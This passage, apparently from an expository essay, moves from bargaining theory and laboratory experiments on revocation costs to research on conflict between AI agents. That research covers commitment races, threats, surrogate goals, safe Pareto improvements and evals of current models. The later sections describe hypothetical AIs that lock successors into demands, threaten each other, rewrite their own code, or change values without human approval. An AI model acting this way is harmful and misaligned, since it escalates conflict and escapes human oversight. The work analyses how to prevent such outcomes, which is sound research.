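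In Pei's model, players divide a new cake every period, and their last division becomes the status quo, which applies whenever both stay flexible. They can also pay a small fee to commit irrevocably. A player who concedes gives up some of today's cake and also sets a precedent for later periods. This precedent can make players less aggressive. If past agreements had no effect on the status quo, players would never commit to less than the whole cake. When past agreements do affect it, there are equilibria in which very patient players with very small fees commit to half in almost every period.

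Suppose players value next period at 99 per cent of this one, the fee is 0.01, and half a cake gives 0.7 of the satisfaction of a whole one. Pei's equations then imply that, starting from an even split, each player commits to half about 97.7 per cent of the time, stays flexible about 2.3 per cent of the time to save the fee, and very rarely demands everything. Demanding everything would set a valuable precedent if it worked, but it works only against a flexible opponent and otherwise destroys that period's cake. Pei proves that such equilibria exist but not that they are the only ones, so the model allows fair division without predicting it.

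### Two laboratory experiments

Few experiments have studied revocation costs. In *Pre-Commitment in Bargaining with Endogenous Credibility*, Chen, Wang and Zong (2023) modified the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers a division and a responder accepts or rejects it. Before the offer, the responder could announce the lowest amount she would accept and choose what she would pay if she accepted less.

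This cost is a fixed sum, like the forfeit of Schelling's house buyer. If a responder demands 5 and sets the cost at 3, an offer of 4 still leaves her 1, so a proposer can expect her to take it. If she sets the cost at 5, no offer below her demand is worth taking. She can therefore make her commitment fully credible just by setting the cost high enough, and she never pays it if the proposer meets her demand. Yet fewer than 40 per cent of responders set the cost that high, even though proposers were more likely to give in and offered more when they did. Women and people averse to unequal outcomes were especially likely to set a cost low enough that they could still back down.

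In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, proposers behaved roughly as Muthoo's theory would lead one to expect, making better offers to responders with higher revocation costs. Responders did not take full advantage of this. A responder might sensibly choose a low cost to keep a deal possible in case the proposer is stubborn too. Chen and colleagues tested for this motive by telling some responders the smallest share their proposer would accept, and the results suggested that it did not explain their choices. Muthoo's game takes the revocation costs as given, so it makes no prediction about which costs people would choose, but a player in it would always want a higher one.

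In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, Chlaß and Miettinen (2025) made commitments irrevocable. They recruited 288 students in Jena, who divided 12 euros with a new partner in each of 16 rounds. If talks failed, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing. A third of the students played an ordinary ultimatum game. In another third, responders could first commit to a minimum share, and in the rest, both sides could commit at the same time.

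A selfish responder who alone can commit should insist on 10 euros, since the proposer gets only 2 from an impasse, but nobody did. Across the two games with commitment, responders' commitments averaged about 6.4 euros, and the most common choice was an even split. Proposers in the ultimatum game were much greedier, although their strategic position was almost the same. When both sides could commit, proposers should in theory have waited, but they committed too, and by the last rounds almost everyone on both sides was asking for 5 or 6 euros.

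By the end of the experiment, agreement was 21 percentage points more likely than in the ultimatum game when only responders could commit, and 26 points more likely when both players could. Responders earned over 2 euros more per round, and proposers earned no less, because far fewer deals fell through. The published version, *Commitment in sequential bargaining* (2026), reports almost 100 per cent efficiency in late rounds.

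Chlaß and Miettinen favour two explanations for why students were fairer when committing than when proposing. Players may reward an opponent who leaves them good options, or they may care about having equal opportunities. A simple dislike of inequality does not explain the difference. A questionnaire on moral reasoning gives some indirect support to the equal-opportunities explanation.

The game in which both sides commit irrevocably resembles the limit of Muthoo's model, where revocation costs are infinite. If both players' costs approach that limit at the same rate, the model selects equal gains over disagreement, here 7 euros for the proposer and 5 for the responder. The students mostly ignored the 2 euros the proposer would get without a deal and settled near 6 each, apparently using the even split to choose among the many equilibria.

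Chen and colleagues test whether bargainers get better offers when backing down costs them more, and Chlaß and Miettinen test how people behave when they cannot back down. Neither experiment tested Muthoo's formula for the shares, which would require two bargainers to face different marginal revocation costs, make their demands simultaneously and negotiate further if those demands are incompatible.

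## The model and the study of conflict among AI agents, 2019 to 2026

Human bargainers have only crude ways of binding themselves. A union leader can stake her job on a wage demand, but she can't rewrite her mind to refuse anything less. AI agents may be able to do something close to that, for instance by handing a negotiation to a successor with fixed instructions. This possibility worries the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation that tries to prevent advanced AI from causing suffering on a vast scale. Its 2021 research overview lists incompatible commitments among the causes of conflict that intelligence alone may not remove.

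In an agenda published in April 2026, the Center on Long-Term Risk describes a simple case in which two AIs can each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of a contested resource. Each needs time to verify what the other has done, so both may lock in the demand before either learns of the other's.

### Commitment races

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, considers agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and don't care how they came to face their options. Such an agent will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and will itself give in to any threat it believes unless it has a reputation to protect. Whichever agent binds itself first can therefore dictate terms to the other, so each wants to commit as early as possible. An agent is late if it learns of the other's commitment before making its own, and it matters little which of them committed earlier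 in time.

The danger is that two agents commit without knowing about each other. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each resolve to punish bullying. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get. When they meet years later, their commitments lead to all-out war.

The disagreement behind such a war could be small. When Bob's satisfaction is the square root of his share, the Nash bargaining solution gives Ann 0.667 of the cake, as before, but the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives her 0.618. If Ann will fight rather than accept less than 0.667, and Bob will fight rather than concede more than 0.618, they go to war over about a twentieth of the cake.

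Learning algorithms can run into a mild version of this problem. In tests described by the Center on Long-Term Risk, Stastny and colleagues paired agents from separate training runs of LOLA, an algorithm that accounts for how the other agent learns. The pairs generally did well in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, which has one obvious cooperative outcome. In a game where two people want to go to a concert together but prefer different composers, the pairs often reached outcomes worse for both than some alternative. The agents had learned different conventions and could not reconcile them, although they had made no threats.

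Kokotajlo argues that even a sensible agent may fail to foresee the disaster and make a better commitment. The motive to commit early works against the motive to think first, so an agent may bind itself before it is wise enough to do so well. He also argues that, although brutal threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people, the same may not hold for AIs. An AI can bind itself by altering its code, may be harder to retaliate against, and may care less about its reputation. These are reasons to take the problem seriously, but we can't infer from them how often a race would end in a collision, and Kokotajlo wrote that he was not certain it was a big problem.

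Leaving the whole matter to more capable AIs may not be enough. According to the Center's overview, they will often be better at cooperating, but even well-behaved early systems would have to bargain over the design of their successors, perhaps with little time.

### Chicken in the 2020 agenda

Clifton (2020) models these races as a game of Chicken in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, the Center's first agenda on the subject. In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. Driving straight stands for committing to carry out a threat unless the other side meets one's demands. In each cell of the table, Ann's payoff comes first.

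| | Bob does not commit | Bob commits |
|---|---|---|
| Ann does not commit | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| Ann commits | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

If Ann commits first and Bob sees it, he loses 1 by giving way and 10 by committing too, so he gives way. If they choose at the same time, there is an equilibrium in which each commits with probability 0.1. Ann then expects −0.1 whether she holds back or commits (0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 10 = −0.1), so she is indifferent. Both commit 1 per cent of the time, which accounts for their whole average loss because the gains and losses from one-sided commitments cancel out.

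Chicken also has two equilibria in which one player commits and the other gives way. If Ann and Bob each expect the equilibrium that favours them, both commit and are certain to crash, so the 1 per cent is not a forecast.

### Two citations and a remark in brackets

Clifton cites Muthoo's 1996 article twice, first in a discussion of credibility, alongside works by Stackelberg, Nash and Bagwell, as an analysis of games in which credible commitment is possible. Clifton does not describe or apply the model.

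The second citation points to the same article for a thorough review of alternating-offers models. This appears to be a mistake, because the article presents a single model without alternating offers. The description fits Muthoo's *Bargaining theory with applications* (1999) much better, since that book covers many bargaining models, including ones with alternating offers. The agenda's reference list includes the article but not the book.

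The closest link to Muthoo's idea is Clifton's remark, in brackets, that someone can make a threat credible by having removed the option of backing down "or made it costly". Suppose Bob threatens Ann. If she gives in, she loses 5 and he gains 5. If she refuses and he carries out the threat, she loses 10 and he loses 2. If he would lose nothing by backing down, he has no reason to carry out the threat once she has refused, so she has no reason to believe him. If he would lose 3 by backing down, he would rather carry out the threat and lose 2. Ann then believes him and does better to give in.

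This is a revocation cost, but it works somewhat differently from Muthoo's. A cost of 1 would not help Bob, because he would still rather back down, and a cost of 300 would help him no more than a cost of 3. In Muthoo's game, every increase in the marginal cost shifts the division a little.

Muthoo's revocation cost lowers a player's own payoff from accepting less than they demanded, whereas a threat lowers the other player's payoff if there is no deal. Suppose that neither Ann nor Bob has a revocation cost, and that Bob can credibly threaten to inflict a loss of 0.5 on Ann if talks fail, without losing anything himself. Her disagreement payoff falls from zero to −0.5, and his share under the Nash bargaining solution rises from 0.5 to 0.75. The basic model fixes disagreement payoffs at zero, so it covers competing demands but not threats of this kind.

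### What partial commitment would change

Clifton draws no conclusions from the model about competing demands between AI agents, so any must be inferred. The linear game suggests, hopefully, that two AIs with known and finite revocation costs would make compatible demands and never end up in conflict. Unlike a driver who has thrown away the steering wheel, they would still be able to relent.

They would also have some protection against mistakes. If both have the same marginal revocation cost k, they can still reach a deal as long as their demands exceed the cake by less than 1/k. The two AIs that each demanded 60 per cent, for 120 per cent in all, could still settle if k were below 5.

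Muthoo's players move simultaneously, so his game contains no race to commit first. Letting Ann go first doesn't create one either. Suppose both players have a revocation cost of k = 99 and Ann demands 0.6. Bob could take the remaining 0.4, but he does slightly better by demanding 0.402, because Ann would rather concede 0.002 than lose the deal. Her concession carries a revocation cost of 0.196 and leaves her with 0.402, less than the 0.5 she could have had by demanding half. The same thing happens at any positive finite revocation cost, provided that the two players resolve their incompatible demands as Muthoo assumes. Bob must accept 0.4 only if Ann's commitment is absolute. The first-mover advantage central to Kokotajlo's argument therefore depends on commitments that nobody can revoke.

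Muthoo takes revocation costs as given, but an AI that can modify itself may be able to choose its own. Suppose Ann and Bob both start with a cost of k = 1. If Ann raises hers to 3, her share goes from 1/2 to 2/3. Bob can restore the even split by raising his to 3, but then Ann has a reason to go higher again. If raising the cost is free, neither has a reason to stop at any finite level. They end up with the same shares as before and less room for error.

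| k for both players | Share of each | Total demands above which talks fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 1.33 |
| 9 | 1/2 | 1.11 |
| 99 | 1/2 | 1.01 |

So the race returns in another form, with each side trying to raise its own revocation cost. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, most people didn't do this even when it would have benefited them, but that is weak evidence about how AI agents would behave. Human law also limits the practice. Clifton observes that it typically doesn't let people who make a threat arrange to be locked up if they fail to carry it out. A similar limit on AI agents would leave the incentive in place but stop revocation costs from rising until the smallest misjudgement was disastrous.

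Each AI could promise to drop its demand for 60 per cent if it found that the other had made an incompatible commitment. But the Center on Long-Term Risk points out in its 2026 agenda that an AI might refuse to make this promise, because an opponent who knew it would back down could exploit it by demanding more. Muthoo's formula supports this. A player who can back down without penalty gets only an eleventh of the cake against an opponent with k = 9.

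### Careful commitments

Clifton's own solution to Chicken is a more careful commitment. Ann and Bob dispute a prize worth 1 to each. Ann commits to punish Bob only if he refuses a particular split, instead of threatening to punish him unless he gives up the whole prize. Each should prefer this if the split gives them more than they expect from the original game. With the payoffs in the table of Chicken above, each expects −0.1, so any division of the prize would be better for both.

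They must then choose among all the divisions, and Clifton suggests using a rule such as the Nash or the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. He calls the scheme brittle because it fails if the two use different rules or estimate the payoffs slightly differently. Such a mismatch led to the conflict between Kokotajlo's two AIs.

A more robust version would have both sides commit to a bargaining procedure, such as alternating offers, instead of a single split. This would bring them close to Muthoo's game, which in effect assumes that players with incompatible demands will go on to bargain. The two sides would still have to agree on the procedure before either made a cruder commitment.

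### Surrogate goals

Another approach accepts that threats may happen and tries to make them harmless. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed surrogate goals in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann coined the name in a 2017 blog post. An agent adopts an additional goal, such as keeping somebody from pressing a harmless button, and treats threats against that goal exactly as it would treat threats against what it really values.

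In Clifton's example, the payoffs are those of the threat game above, except that Bob loses only 1.9 by carrying out a threat against Ann's surrogate goal, compared with 2 for her true goal. She is equally likely to give in to either threat, so he prefers to threaten the surrogate goal. If she gives in nine times out of ten, this brings him 4.31 on average instead of 4.30. Ann's average loss falls from 5.5 to 4.5, because when she refuses, somebody merely presses the button. She still loses 5 whenever she gives in, so a surrogate goal protects her from carried-out threats but not from extortion.

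A surrogate goal works only if Bob believes that Ann will act on it. Clifton doubts that advanced AI systems will have goals that others can easily identify, and it isn't clear how to train a system to choose a suitable surrogate. Ann may also want a second surrogate goal to protect the first, then a third to protect the second, and so on. Each must be a slightly more attractive target than the last, so she may end up giving away much more than she would have with only one.

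### Safe Pareto improvements

Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer generalised the idea in 2022 to safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how agents bargain that leave no side worse off, whatever strategies they would otherwise have used. Unlike careful commitments, these changes don't require the agents to agree on a fair division.

The Center on Long-Term Risk illustrates this with two agents negotiating over the values of a successor AI. One demands half, and the other demands 80 per cent and threatens to set off a doomsday device if refused. Each could keep its demand but add a clause saying that if the other has a similar clause and talks fail, both will try to seize control without doomsday devices. The clause makes the worst outcome less bad without either agent conceding anything. Muthoo's players, by contrast, avoid disaster because they can back down from their demands, and how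 much each gets depends on their revocation costs.

The main difficulty is moral hazard, because a clause like this gives the players less to fear from committing. Suppose that it reduced each player's loss from a crash in Chicken from 10 to 2. If Ann and Bob still committed 10 per cent of the time, the average loss to each would fall from 0.1 to 0.02. But in the new mixed equilibrium each commits half the time, so they crash 25 per cent of the time and each loses 0.5 on average, five times as much as before.

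For this reason, an agent has grounds to take part only if doing so won't lead the other to demand more. The 2026 agenda considers two versions of this condition. Under the first, Ann must make the same demands she would have made if Bob had refused to take part. Under the second, she must make the demands she would have made if she had known in advance that he would refuse. Ann meets the first but not the second if, for example, she demands 60 per cent whether or not Bob takes part, but would have demanded only half without the prospect of a milder conflict. Researchers at the Center have not settled whether the second condition is necessary.

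Agents may also insist on different improvements, which recreates the original bargaining problem as a dispute over which improvement to adopt. DiGiovanni and colleagues showed in 2024 that each agent can prefer to join a scheme that leaves it no worse off than if it had conceded everything. This limits the damage but still allows a bad result. Their proof assumes that agents commit independently, that they don't expect those who stay out to bargain harder against those who join, and that each can verify how the other would have responded to different commitments. The first assumption excludes the influence of one agent's commitment on another's, which is what makes a commitment race worth winning, though unpublished work at the Center suggests that the core argument may hold without it.

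Oesterheld has raised a more basic doubt. Showing that a scheme improves on the agents' default strategies doesn't explain why they should use it instead of some third strategy. Finding a suitable scheme can also be hard. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, study improvements based on commitments that others can verify afterwards. For some settings they give efficient algorithms for deciding whether an improvement exists, but for others they prove the problem NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves it efficiently in every case.

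### Transparency between agents

All these schemes depend on agents being able to inspect one another, and so does Muthoo's equilibrium, in which both players know both revocation costs. Clifton notes that transparency makes accidental double commitments less likely, since a country under close observation can hardly build a doomsday device in secret. But transparency also gives agents more reason to commit, because a commitment has little bargaining value if the other side can't see it.

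Massey's (2014) thesis *Essays on the use of commitment and tough negotiation tactics in bargaining*, which Muthoo co-supervised, examines a player who can either commit or bluff. If the opponent can't tell the difference, bluffing is just as effective and keeps the player's options open, so the opponent learns to ignore such claims. If the opponent has a good chance of exposing a bluff, a genuine commitment becomes worth making, and the opponent has to yield to it. Technology for detecting bluffs can therefore harm the side that uses it in the long run. Better tools for reading an AI's intentions might similarly harm whoever negotiates with it.

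### Testing current models

The Center's recent work is partly an attempt to stop early systems from closing off these options. The Center expects that advanced AIs will probably adopt safe Pareto improvements on their own, but fears that hasty commitments could prevent them from doing so. For instance, a developer might forbid its AI to change its values without human approval. If a war then killed everyone who could approve a change, the AI could no longer adopt a surrogate goal.

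In February 2026 the Center held a workshop on what AI companies could do about this. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026), outside participants urged it to clarify the concepts and to test models for unambiguously bad behaviour. The April agenda includes plans to test whether models endorse irreversible commitments without considering safer ones, first in conversations and then in negotiations between AI agents that delegate to others. *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) sets out how to begin. The agenda reports, from informal experience, that current models mostly reason poorly about safe Pareto improvements even when given a good deal of background. It also cautions that clear failures may appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts, and that it is uncertain how much they would reveal about later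 systems.
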